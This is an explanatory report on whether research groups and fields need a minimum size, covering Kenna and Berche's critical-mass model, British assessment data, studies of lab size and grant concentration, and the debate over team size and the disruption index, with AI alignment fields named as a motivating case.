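# Critical mass, minimum field size and agglomeration effects in scientific research

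## What do "critical mass" and "agglomeration" mean in research?

In nuclear physics, a critical mass is the amount of fissile material needed to sustain a chain reaction. In science policy, the phrase refers to the claim that a research group, department or whole subject needs a minimum number of researchers to work properly. In economic geography, agglomeration means the concentration of firms and workers in the same places. In research, an agglomeration effect is a change in each researcher's output caused by having more researchers nearby. Advocates of large institutes often use the two ideas together, but either can hold without the other. For example, if each new colleague helps the others a little, whatever the group's size, there is an agglomeration effect but no critical mass.

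Whether a field needs a minimum size matters to AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act on the aims people intend for them. Two of its young lines of work are interpretability, which examines a trained AI model's internal workings to explain what it computes, and agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they could be aligned. If there is a minimum size, a funder who spreads money thinly over both could leave each of them below it. If there isn't, hiring even one good researcher is useful straight away.

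### The phrase in science policy

Officials have mostly used "critical mass" as an argument for concentrating money. Harrison (2009), in *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?*, describes how they used it in Britain to justify funding a few universities in Oxford, Cambridge and London at the expense of the rest. He had seen the same argument in his work on Soviet aero-engine research of the 1930s and 1940s. Soviet officials first spread funds over many competing designers, but funded projects were hard to stop and costs multiplied. Higher authorities then declared the effort too scattered and turned to a few big projects. These became monopolies that raised costs and restricted output, so officials returned to competition and the cycle began again. Harrison treats whether a critical mass exists, and how large it is, as factual questions. He thinks the answers probably differ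 between art history and particle accelerators, and doesn't claim to know them.

Nobody had put a convincing number on "critical mass" either. Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, cite a 2010 report by the firm Evidence that defined it as "some minimum size threshold for effective performance". Evidence found that larger units tended to have more citations, but found no sign of a threshold. Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers several questions. Wellings (2003), in *Beware the red herring in pursuit of excellence*, wanted to ask separately whether larger departments do better academic work, are better organisations and have better commercial prospects.

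### Four levels and three minimums

A claim about size needs to specify what kind of unit it describes. In this report, a team is the people who wrote one paper, a group is the researchers in one laboratory or department unit, a cluster is the researchers in one place, and a field is everyone working on one subject. Twelve people working on a subject make a field of the same size whether they share a building or are spread across twelve countries, but only those who share a building work near each other. Evidence that a group of three is too small is therefore little help in judging whether a field of three hundred is.

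Even the meaning of "group" varies between countries. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, use it for the staff a British university submitted to a national assessment under one discipline. Such a group may exclude department members who do no research, or include people from several departments. In Germany, they note, groups tend to form around individual senior professors, so a minimum group size measured in Britain would not apply there directly.

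A claim about a minimum also has to specify what fails below it. The survival minimum is the size below which a group or field dies out because it cannot replace the people who retire or leave. Kenna and Berche's "lower critical mass", the size a group should reach to avoid extinction, is meant as a survival minimum. The first-result minimum is the size needed to produce anything worth having. It can be as low as one, since a lone mathematician may prove the founding theorem of a subject that then dies with her. The growth minimum is the size above which a field recruits and pays for new members without outside support. A patron's money can keep a field above its survival minimum for decades without the field ever getting near its growth minimum. The minimum viable field size is the smallest number of active researchers with which a field keeps producing research and replacing its members,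 whether or not it grows.

### How output changes with headcount

People who say that size matters in research can mean different relationships between a laboratory's size and its output. An invented example shows the differences. Four subjects each have laboratories of 4, 16, 36 and 64 researchers, and we count the papers each laboratory publishes in a year. In all four subjects, the laboratory with 16 researchers publishes 16 papers. The figures in brackets are papers per researcher.

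| Researchers | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (1.0) | 8 (2.0) | 2 (0.5) | 0 (0) |
| 16 | 16 (1.0) | 16 (1.0) | 16 (1.0) | 16 (1.0) |
| 36 | 36 (1.0) | 24 (0.67) | 54 (1.5) | 36 (1.0) |
| 64 | 64 (1.0) | 32 (0.5) | 128 (2.0) | 64 (1.0) |

Under constant returns, each researcher adds one paper regardless of the laboratory's size. Under diminishing returns, each new researcher adds less than the one before, and under increasing returns, each adds more. In the threshold column, a laboratory with fewer than 16 people publishes nothing, while a laboratory with 16 or more publishes one paper per person.

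For a funder with 64 researchers to place, the better laboratory size depends on which column is right. Sixteen laboratories of four would publish 128 papers under diminishing returns, 32 under increasing returns and none with the threshold. One laboratory of 64 would publish 32 papers under diminishing returns, 128 under increasing returns and 64 with the threshold.

Rising output per head does not establish a threshold. In the increasing-returns column, it rises from 0.5 to 2.0 papers, but the laboratory does not fail at any size, since even four people publish two papers. To show a threshold, a researcher needs observations on both sides of it and a break between them. Berche and colleagues report that in British data, research quality per head rises with group size but does not jump.

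The opposite mistake is to infer from a smooth average that no group has a threshold. If some groups need five people and others fifteen, depending on their equipment or their problem, a curve averaged over hundreds of groups will slope gently upward even though each group has a threshold. A smooth average is evidence against one common threshold for a discipline, but a particular laboratory may still have its own.

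Economists often summarise such a curve with an elasticity, the percentage by which output changes when size rises by one per cent. For total output it is 1 in the constant-returns column, 0.5 under diminishing returns and 1.5 under increasing returns. For output per researcher it is lower by exactly one, so any figure above zero means that researchers are more productive at larger sizes. If the elasticity of each researcher's output with respect to cluster size is 0.1, doubling the cluster raises that output by about 7 per cent, since 2 to the power 0.1 is about 1.07. A curve with a threshold has no single elasticity, so an estimate from large clusters may be useless for predicting what happens to a field of ten people.

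### Who goes first

The table assumes the researchers are already there. Whether anyone joins is a separate problem. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) is a sociology paper on this problem, and much later discussion of critical mass in collective action comes from it. It deals with collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed. A production function is the curve relating what people contribute to the chance of getting the good.

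Their simplest example is a pothole. In a middle-class district the first telephone call to city hall makes the chance of a repair 0.4, the second raises it to 0.7, the third to 0.8, and by the sixth call it has reached only 0.90. This is a decelerating function. In a poor district with little political influence, twenty calls bring the chance to 0.01 and forty to 0.1, and then the next twenty take it to 0.9. That is an accelerating function, with long start-up costs before anything much happens. (A straight line and a single step, like the deciding vote in an election, are other possible shapes. Economists usually assume an S-shaped curve, which accelerates at first and decelerates later.)

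Let P(r) be the probability of success after r units of contribution, V the value of success to one person and k the cost of a unit. The net payoff from contributing r units is V·P(r) − k·r, so another unit raises the payoff only where the slope of P exceeds k/V. A decelerating curve is steepest at the start, so once somebody contributes, the slope falls and the others have less reason to contribute. An accelerating curve is nearly flat at the start, so in a group of identical people with modest means nobody contributes, even when all of them would gain from success. If contributions do begin, each makes the next more worthwhile, so participation keeps growing.

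For Oliver and colleagues, the critical mass is the set of people who get a project past the flat part of the curve, and it may be just one person. They imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that will each lose $20,000 in value if the local school closes, and a $100,000 lawsuit that is certain to save it. No ordinary owner would pay $100,000 to avoid losing $20,000, but a developer who owns 50 of the houses would avoid losing $1 million, for a net gain of $900,000. Agreements can have the same effect. On one of their accelerating curves, a resident contributing $10,000 alone would need a stake of $641,026 to make it worthwhile. If residents pledge the full $100,000 on the condition that everybody pays or nobody does, any stake above $10,000 is enough.

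Readers have often taken critical mass theory to be about thresholds. In their 2001 retrospective, *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell objected that this reading fits only the accelerating phase, where early contributors bear the start-up costs and draw others in. In the decelerating phase, early contributors supply the good and everyone else free-rides. A related family of models does centre on thresholds, with each person joining once enough others have. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces these models to the game theorist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter, and lists attendance at faculty seminars among Schelling's applications. With the same potential audience, a seminar may end up either full or empty.

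It is uncertain how much of this applies to science. A new field's shared tools and first convincing results look like collective goods with high start-up costs, so the accelerating case is a plausible description of its early years. But the 1985 theory rests on algebra and simulation, and it assumes that people know the curve and one another's contributions, which nobody in a new field does. Scientists also get private rewards for going first, such as credit and jobs, unlike people who call about potholes. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that when the cost of a good varies little with the number of people who share it, larger groups should act more often, because they are more likely to contain a few highly interested and resourceful members. A theorem fits this condition, since proving it takes the same work however many people use it.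 This may be the most useful point for research, because it implies that the number of people who might take up a subject could matter more than the number already in it.

### Why size and success are hard to untangle

Large groups and crowded places tend to look successful. Carlino and Kerr's review of the economics of innovation reports that innovative activity is more concentrated than industrial activity. An agglomeration effect would produce that pattern, and so would knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one researcher's knowledge gives to others who did not pay for it. But the pattern would also appear under reverse causation, where success produces size simply because good places attract good people. Berche and colleagues call this "better becomes bigger" and reject it as the main mechanism because it should lead to unbounded cumulative advantage, whereas the rise in quality slows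 in large groups. That evidence is suggestive at best. Universities hire within budgets and teaching needs, so even a famous department has a limited number of posts, and attraction could level off too.

Survivorship bias is a harder problem because most of the missing evidence is permanently lost. Suppose ten fields begin with five people each and nine of them fade out. A historian who studies the tenth finds plenty of letters, memoirs and prize lectures, and may conclude that five people are enough, when the record of all ten would suggest that fields starting with five people usually fail. Oliver and colleagues make a related claim about collective action in general, which they assert but do not measure. They say that most opportunities for it have significant start-up costs and that usually nothing happens. Even good administrative data have this gap. The British assessment that Kenna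 and Berche used covered staff in post on 31 October 2007, so it omits any group that had closed the year before, and a single snapshot cannot show directly at what size groups close.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as part of a group, and they usually decide after they know the outcome. In Kenna and Berche's data on statistics groups, the largest entry, with 30 people, was a joint submission by Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. With it included, quality appeared to fall as the biggest groups grew. They removed it, reasoning that two universities do not make one cohesive group, and then estimated that quality stops rising at a group size of 17.4 ± 5.6 people. Their reasoning is sensible, but they looked for a reason to exclude the entry only after they saw that the plot looked odd.

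The boundaries of a cluster are also hard to draw. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* bases them on the relationships among research laboratories instead of city limits, because one metropolitan area can contain several separate groups of laboratories. Knowledge also crosses any such boundary. According to *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, 80.7 per cent of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other technology clusters.

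The problem is worse for fields. Early members may have published under other names and in other journals, unaware that they belonged to a field, and later histories tend to count those whose work contributed to its eventual success. Some network researchers avoid the labels and date a field from when joint papers connect most of its authors, but they still have to choose which papers to include.

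The best available remedy for reverse causation is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes researchers' conditions for reasons unrelated to their work. If a burst pipe forces half the laboratories in a building to move across town, the quality of their research did not cause the move. A later gap between their research and that of the laboratories that stayed is therefore much better evidence about the effect of proximity than a comparison of Oxford with a small college. The method needs an event that affects some researchers but not similar ones. Such events are common enough for buildings and cities but rare for whole fields, so the evidence is weakest at the level where people most want to know the minimum size.

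## Does a research group have to reach a minimum size?

The physicists Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche have made the most detailed attempt to measure critical mass in research groups. They modelled a group much as physicists model a collection of interacting particles. *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010) sets out the idea, and *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010) gives figures for 24 subjects.

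### Kenna and Berche's model

Take a group of N people. Each has some individual strength a, which covers talent but also equipment, teaching load and outside collaborators. Each pair of colleagues who exchange ideas adds a further amount b. Since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the group's total strength is

S = Na + N(N − 1)b/2.

Four people form 6 pairs and eight people form 28, so the second term grows much faster than the first. Dividing by N gives the quality per person, s = (a − b/2) + (b/2)N, which rises linearly with group size.

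Quality per head cannot keep rising at the same rate as a group grows, because nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues. Kenna and Berche assume that a group larger than N_upper splits into subgroups, so each member has about as many close colleagues as before, however many people the group hires. Quality per head then either levels off or keeps rising slowly as the subgroups learn from one another. Kenna and Berche therefore fit two joined lines to quality per head as a function of group size N, a1 + b1N up to N_upper and a2 + b2N beyond it, with b2 smaller than b1.

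They find N_lower by asking which group would gain most from one extra researcher. Suppose the second line is flat. A newcomer to a large group then adds the plateau quality, a1 + b1·N_upper, without changing anyone else's quality. Below the breakpoint, total strength is a1N + b1N², which grows at the rate a1 + 2b1N because the newcomer also makes each existing member a little better. The two amounts are equal when N is half of N_upper, and this size is N_lower. A group between N_lower and N_upper gains more from the extra person than a large group does.

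For applied mathematics, with quality scored from 0 to 100, Kenna and Berche estimated a1 = 5, b1 = 2.5 and N_upper = 12. A group of 4 then has a quality of 5 + 2.5 × 4 = 15 per head and a total strength of 60. A fifth member raises quality to 17.5 per head and total strength to 87.5, a gain of 27.5. A ninth member raises the total strength of a group of 8 from 200 to 247.5, a gain of 47.5. If quality stays flat at 35 per head above 12 members, a cluster larger than that gains 35 from each new member. Of these three groups, a new person therefore adds the most to the group of 8 and the least to the group of 4.

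That ranking assumes there is only one post to fill. If a funder gives the group of 4 four new people at once, its strength goes from 60 to 200, a gain of 35 per new person, which is the same as a large group would have gained. With eight new people it reaches 12 members and a strength of 420, a gain of 45 per new person. So even on this model a group of 4 can be a good investment if the funder will add enough people.

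The flat second line is a simplification. Kenna and Berche fitted a slope of 0.4 above the breakpoint in applied mathematics, and using it changes the answer considerably. The table gives the gain in total strength from one extra person, with the second line meeting the first at 12.

| Group size before | Gain if the second line is flat | Gain if its slope is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
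| 8 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 35 | 46.6 |
| 30 | 35 | 54.6 |
| 80 | 35 | 94.6 |

When the second line slopes, a group of 20 gains nearly as much as a group of 8, and a group of 30 gains more. From about 40 members upwards, a large group gains more than any group below the breakpoint could. The break-even size for a smaller group compared with a group of 30 also rises, from 6 members to 9 or 10. Kenna and Berche's algebra still gives exactly half of N_upper, but only because they use the same N in both formulas, although they are comparing a small group with a large one.

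This matters less in subjects where the second line is nearly flat, such as physics, where they put the slope at 0.05. They also suggest that quality may stop rising altogether at a second, higher breakpoint, which would limit what the very largest groups gain.

### The British assessment data

Kenna and Berche tested the model on the results of the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the work of British university researchers from world-leading (4*) down to unclassified. A group's score is the percentage of its work at 4*, plus three-sevenths of the percentage at 3* and one-seventh of the percentage at 2*. The English funding council used the same weights to distribute money. A group with only 4* work would score 100.

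The upper values below are from Berche and colleagues, and the lower ones are from Kenna and Berche's original estimates.

| Subject | N_upper | N_lower |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | at most 4 | at most 2 |
| French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian languages | 6 ± 1 | 3.2 ± 0.4 |
| Economics | 11 ± 3 | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
| Applied mathematics | 13 ± 2 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Statistics and operational research | 17 ± 6 | 9 ± 3 |
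| Philosophy and theology | 19 ± 3 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Biology | 21 ± 4 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| Physics | 25 ± 5 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| English literature | 32 ± 3 | 15.9 ± 1.4 |
| Chemistry | 36 ± 13 | 18.1 ± 6.4 |
| Medical sciences | 41 ± 8 | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science (three candidates) | 11 ± 5, 33 ± 9 or 49 ± 10 | 5.6 ± 2.4, 16.3 ± 4.3 or 24.6 ± 5.0 |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. The pure mathematics data showed no breakpoint. Since the smallest group had four members, Kenna and Berche inferred that N_upper must be four or fewer, but the data would look the same if the field had no breakpoint. In computer science, three breakpoints fitted about equally well, which they attributed to a mixture of subdisciplines with different working habits. In chemistry, statistics and economics, their tests could not rule out a single straight line. They left out engineering because they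 saw no clear pattern.

English literature has a higher N_upper than physics, which is also odd because literature scholars mostly write alone. If N_upper were the number of colleagues with whom a researcher can usefully work, we would expect physics to have the higher value. Kenna and Berche never observed who talked to whom. They inferred the strength of communication from the slope of the line, so anything else that improves as groups grow, such as lighter teaching loads, would look like communication in their results.

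The bigger difficulty is that other curves fit almost as well. In applied mathematics, the two joined lines account for 74.2 per cent of the variation in quality. A logarithmic curve, which rises ever more slowly and has no breakpoint, accounts for 72.8 per cent with one fewer parameter. A power law accounts for 72.5 per cent, a cubic 70.6 and a quadratic 67.2. In statistics and operational research, the cubic fits slightly better than the two lines. Kenna and Berche prefer the two lines because they follow from a mechanism, and they say they know of no way to derive critical masses from the other curves.

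That is a fair reason to prefer a model, but both the critical masses and the practical advice depend on which model is chosen. On the fitted logarithmic curve, one more person adds about 31 points of strength to a group of 4, about 40 to a group of 8 and about 52 to a group of 20. A funder who believed that curve would put every new post in the biggest group. The gap between the two fits is 1.4 percentage points on about 45 groups, which is too small to settle which model a funder should follow.

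None of the curves has a jump, and Kenna and Berche don't claim one. In 2015, they and their co-authors called the critical mass "not directly perceptible or measurable". Individual groups can also be far from the average. In statistics, Nottingham scored 45.7 with 9 people, while Southampton scored 40.7 with 28.9 (the fraction is part-time staff). In physics, Lancaster came top for quality with 26 staff, while Cambridge, the largest group, had 141.25.

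This leaves N_lower as a rule for allocating posts. Kenna and Berche also mean it as the minimum size a group needs to survive, but their derivation doesn't address groups closing. The assessment included applied mathematics and physics groups with a single member and a biology group with three. Kenna and Berche point to something like extinction only in chemistry, where the smallest group had ten members. They suggest that most of the smaller ones had already disappeared, but universities may equally have avoided opening chemistry departments that small. Only records that follow groups from one assessment to the next could show which explanation is right.

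### Does size produce quality, or quality size?

The same assessment is also consistent with the opposite explanation, that quality leads to size. University Alliance's *Funding research excellence* (2011) is a study of eight subjects by the research firm Evidence for an association of 23 British universities, which had an interest in keeping funds spread out. In the panels' grades, Evidence found roughly the same pattern as Kenna and Berche, in which quality may rise with size among small units and then stops rising. Evidence suggested that small units that do good work attract money and expand, while large units that do poor work lose money and shrink or close. In the foreword, the association claims that the report "demonstrates conclusively" that quality drives scale. The study presents this only as a hypothesis, and a comparison of units at one date cannot establish it.

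Evidence also found no significant correlation between unit size and either papers per head or citations per paper. This fits poorly with Kenna and Berche's argument, since better communication ought to improve these measures as well as the grades. The panels may have noticed good qualities that citation counts miss. Berche and colleagues found that in physics the correlation between citation impact and panel grades was only 0.48, so the two measure different things. Alternatively, the panels may have been kinder to big, familiar departments.

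Kenna and Berche give the same answer to the charge of bias as to reverse causation, which is that it would make measured quality keep rising with size, with no breakpoint. The answer is no stronger here, because the effect of bias could level off. Once every panel member has heard of a department, another ten staff won't make it more famous. Their better argument is that they found breakpoints in subjects as different as archaeology and European languages, which probably don't assess research the way the sciences do.

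People who change jobs provide better evidence. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2022) on 78,000 American academics in 25 disciplines. They compared mid-career researchers who moved to places with more funded staff and students with similar researchers who moved to places with fewer, 778 people in all. They concluded that prestigious universities produce more largely because this extra labour makes their groups bigger, not because their faculty are more talented. Moves are not random, since a university may offer a well-staffed post to someone whose output is already rising. Still, it is hard to explain the result entirely by successful researchers attracting larger groups. The result supports the claim that larger groups produce more papers, which would be true even if each member were no more productive.

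### Inside a single laboratory

The assessment data understate the size of research groups. They include mostly permanent academic staff, many of whom run their own laboratories, and leave out most of the postdocs and PhD students who work for them. They can also omit other contributors. In *Two cultures* (2020), Kenna recalls that Coventry, his own university, submitted nine staff for mathematical sciences when more than fifteen people were contributing to the research.

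Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied the smaller unit of one leader and the people who work for that leader. They emailed 2,849 British biologists and got usable replies from 398. The average laboratory had 7.3 people, including the leader. If every biology department had laboratories of that size, Kenna and Berche's N_lower of 10.4 staff in biology would mean about 76 people. The two sets of findings can both be right, because a department may benefit from a tenth laboratory even if none of its laboratories benefits from being large.

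Cook and colleagues found that the average laboratory had published 22 papers over five years, and that the number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57. A laboratory with twice the people therefore published only about 48 per cent more. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation. On the face of it, the less-than-proportional increase fits the expectation that big laboratories are inefficient because they hold too many meetings and their leaders have too little time for each member.

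Their second analysis gives a different explanation. They fitted a straight line to the same data and got 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each member apart from the leader. Adding a curve to the line didn't significantly improve the fit, so there was no sign that the twentieth member contributed less than the fifth. Output per head falls all the same, because the leader's ten papers are shared among more and more people:

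| People in the laboratory | Papers in five years | Papers per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

So the diminishing returns come from counting the leader as an ordinary member. Whether small laboratories are better value depends on what leaders cost. A leader produces about five times as much as another member, so if a leader also costs five times as much, small and large laboratories produce the same number of papers for the money. Cook and colleagues doubt that British leaders cost that much more than their staff, so they recommend funding more leaders with small groups. They admit that hiring more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders.

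The figure of ten papers should be treated with some caution. Papers in the sample had 9.3 authors on average, so a leader's total includes a lot of collaboration with other laboratories, but when Cook and colleagues counted only papers with the leader as first or last author, the exponent was almost the same, at 0.56. Productive leaders also win grants and hire people, which would make each extra member seem to contribute more than they do. The study only counts papers, so it can't show whether small groups do more original work.

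Larger laboratories did receive slightly more citations per paper. The exponent was 0.12, which means that a laboratory twice as large received about 9 per cent more citations per paper. Cook and colleagues call this a diminishing return too, which is a little misleading, because citations per paper are already an average and any exponent above zero means that the average rises with laboratory size.

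These results show no sign that a laboratory must reach a minimum size to produce work. The sample included leaders with no staff at all, and the fitted line predicts more papers per head for them than for anyone else. There is also no good evidence of an ideal size. The Scientist's *Lab size study stirs debate* reported that an earlier draft of the study put the ideal laboratory at 10 to 15 members. The published version instead recommends many small groups and notes that earlier claims of an optimum had limited statistical support.

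### Other studies of size and funding

Research on whole departments is just as inconclusive. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012), in *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, report that one team found that publications per head in American departments rose with department size at a diminishing rate, but another team reanalysed the same data and found no statistically significant effect. A study of 180 microbiology groups in Norway found that articles per head did not depend on group size.

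Abramo and colleagues criticize this literature for lumping different fields together. In Italian universities, biochemists published more than twice as many papers per head as plant scientists. A biochemistry article received about 24 citations in eight years, compared with about 7 for an article on fungi. If large departments have a higher proportion of biochemists, they will look more productive even if size itself has no effect.

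The effect of size also seems to depend on whether the unit studied is a team or a whole institution. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* covered 12 studies of research teams. Three found increasing returns to size, three constant returns and three diminishing returns, while two found that medium-sized teams did best and one was unclear. Of 13 studies of whole universities or institutes, nine found increasing returns. Shared buildings, libraries and equipment might explain the difference. If so, the case for size applies to institutions and gives no reason to enlarge any particular laboratory.

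Funders usually set the size of a grant, not the number of people in a group. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large sums to a few researchers or smaller sums to many. Most of the papers favoured spreading the money, though 28 of them were short opinion pieces, comments or blog posts. Firmer evidence comes from 19 studies that compared grant size with results. Seventeen found that larger grants brought no improvement, a worse result, or gains that shrank or stopped above some level. The other two found that larger grants did better, but did not look for a point where the gains began to shrink.

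The funding level above which returns diminished varied widely. At one American funding institute, output per laboratory fell once annual funding passed about $750,000, although Cook and colleagues object that the analysis offered no statistical evidence for the peak. At another, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million a grant. A third study found that regular heart and lung research grants, with a median of $1.87 million, had a similar citation impact per million dollars to smaller grants from stimulus money, with a median of $1.03 million.

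Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and they cite several studies that favour teams of about five to eight people. Their evidence that grants can be too large is much stronger, because most of the 19 studies looked for the point where extra money stops helping and few looked for the point where money starts to help. Nearly half of the 92 papers in the review cover medical research, and more than half concern the United States or Canada. The review also leaves out studies of departments, so it can't confirm or refute Kenna and Berche.

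A group might publish plenty and still fail to train successors. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) compared researchers by the size of the group that trained them. In chemistry and physics, for 1990 to 1995, those from small groups were more likely to stay in research and train up to five people. Those from big groups were more likely to train more than five, but also more likely to drop out. Students and groups choose each other, so some of this difference may have existed before the training began. Still, if small groups were too small to replace their members, one would expect the opposite result.

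## Can a team or a field be too large?

Counts of papers and trainees don't measure whether a group's work changes the direction of its field. A large team could publish more papers and collect more citations while mostly refining accepted ideas. If so, funders would need to consider a maximum team size as well as a minimum.

### Do small teams change science more?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) compared papers, patents and software projects by team size in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2019, covers more than 65 million items from 1954 to 2014.

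They relied on the disruption index, which starts from a simple idea. If later researchers cite a paper but not the work it drew on, the paper has displaced that work. If they cite both, the paper has developed it. The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R),

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, N_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D runs from −1 (every later paper cites the old work too) to 1 (nobody does).

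Suppose ten later papers cite a paper. Six of them cite none of its references, and four cite at least one. Another ten papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Then D = (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10) = 0.1, so the paper is mildly disruptive.

Small teams scored higher on disruption for papers, patents and software. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their work.

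Small and large teams do different kinds of research, which explains part of the difference. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. The effect is tiny in absolute terms, since each extra author lowered D by 0.00018 and a scientist's ten-author paper would therefore score about 0.0016 below her solo paper. But most papers score close to zero, so even a shift this small can move a paper past many others in a ranking, which is how Wu and colleagues reported most of their results.

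In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely unconnected projects. But in his own data, among papers that acknowledged money from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or applicants may write them because they expect reviewers to be cautious.

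### The argument over the index

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, N_B and N_R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They were criticizing a related study by Park, Leahey and Funk, which used the index to argue that science was becoming less disruptive. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that their database recorded as having no references, and 93 did have references.

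Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when they exclude such papers. They added that their critics' data included millions of editorials and obituaries, and some Dr. Seuss books, which do not cite other work. *Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics' title was milder. The version that Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) lists states that data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

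Missing references probably don't explain why the ordinary disruption index falls as teams grow. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, left out papers with fewer than five references and still found the decline.

Long reference lists are a more serious problem. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited one famous article. Of the six papers that cite the paper but none of its original references, two also cite the famous article, as do 80 papers that cite neither the paper nor its original references. Now D = (4 − 6)/(4 + 6 + 90) = −0.02. One extra reference has changed the paper from mildly disruptive to slightly developmental.

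Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same period, so large teams could look less disruptive merely because more of their papers are recent and have longer reference lists. After allowing for references and citations in 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had a very small effect on disruption, and that this effect turned from negative to positive at eight authors.

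Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, traced this result to counting only five years of citations, which misses the late recognition that small teams tend to get. Using the same model, they also found that larger teams looked more disruptive after five years, but when they counted ten or more years of citations, smaller teams again looked more disruptive.

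Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried every combination of the choices on which the two sides differed, along with some variants of the index. This gave 320 analyses of 108,322 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. Small teams had a statistically significant advantage in 222 of them and large teams in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 analyses they thought defensible, which compare papers by the same author, control for citation counts and use at least ten years of citations. Small teams had a significant advantage in 58 of these.

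The advantage was too small to matter much. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth for disruption was 30 per cent. A funder who believes in the index should therefore give far more weight to a team's members than to its size.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie reopened the question of whether the index rises or falls with team size. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, and the index then rose with team size. This may overcorrect. A solo author who cites ten works has presumably chosen the ten that mattered most, but ten works picked at random from a team's list of forty will miss many that the team built on, making the team's paper look more independent of earlier research than it was.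 Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic and don't claim that it measures the effect of adding an author.

They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. The average rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The new index also separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index does.

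Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within the month that the new index wrongly rates important papers as disruptive. If 1,000 papers cite a paper and only 400 cite one of its references, at least 600 must cite the paper without that reference, so the comparison comes out positive whatever the paper contributed. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, and in a simple average these outweigh the few that mattered. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium, soon after another team had made one from rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits its history, and +0.61 on the new one. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives much-cited references more weight, which might meet the objection, but their main results weight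 all references equally.

The reply also has a weakness. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with the same number of references, team papers were more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5 per cent of the old index. So teams write more papers that lean heavily on earlier work, but not necessarily fewer disruptive ones. Researchers still disagree about whether team size has a positive or negative effect. None of these studies found a team size below which disruptive work stops, and solo authors produce plenty of it.

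### When a whole field gets crowded

A field can have too many papers even if all its teams are small. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They argue that when a field publishes very many papers, referees and readers can't give each one much thought, so they judge it by its relation to famous papers they already know. Authors then have to cite those papers to get published and read. They also argue that so many new ideas compete at once that few hold people's attention long enough to gain a following.

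To test this, Chu and Evans measured how unequally citations were distributed in each subject and year, and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next. In larger fields, citations were more concentrated and the ranking was more stable. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt earlier work, though the disruption finding relies on a disputed index.

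Fields usually get bigger as they get older, so age could produce the same pattern. In their supplement, Chu and Evans describe how this might happen and say they can't rule it out. A small new field tries several lines of research and settles on a productive one, which then attracts more people. On this account, agreement on a few central papers allowed the field to grow and isn't a symptom of overcrowding. Researchers may also keep citing an old paper because it was right.

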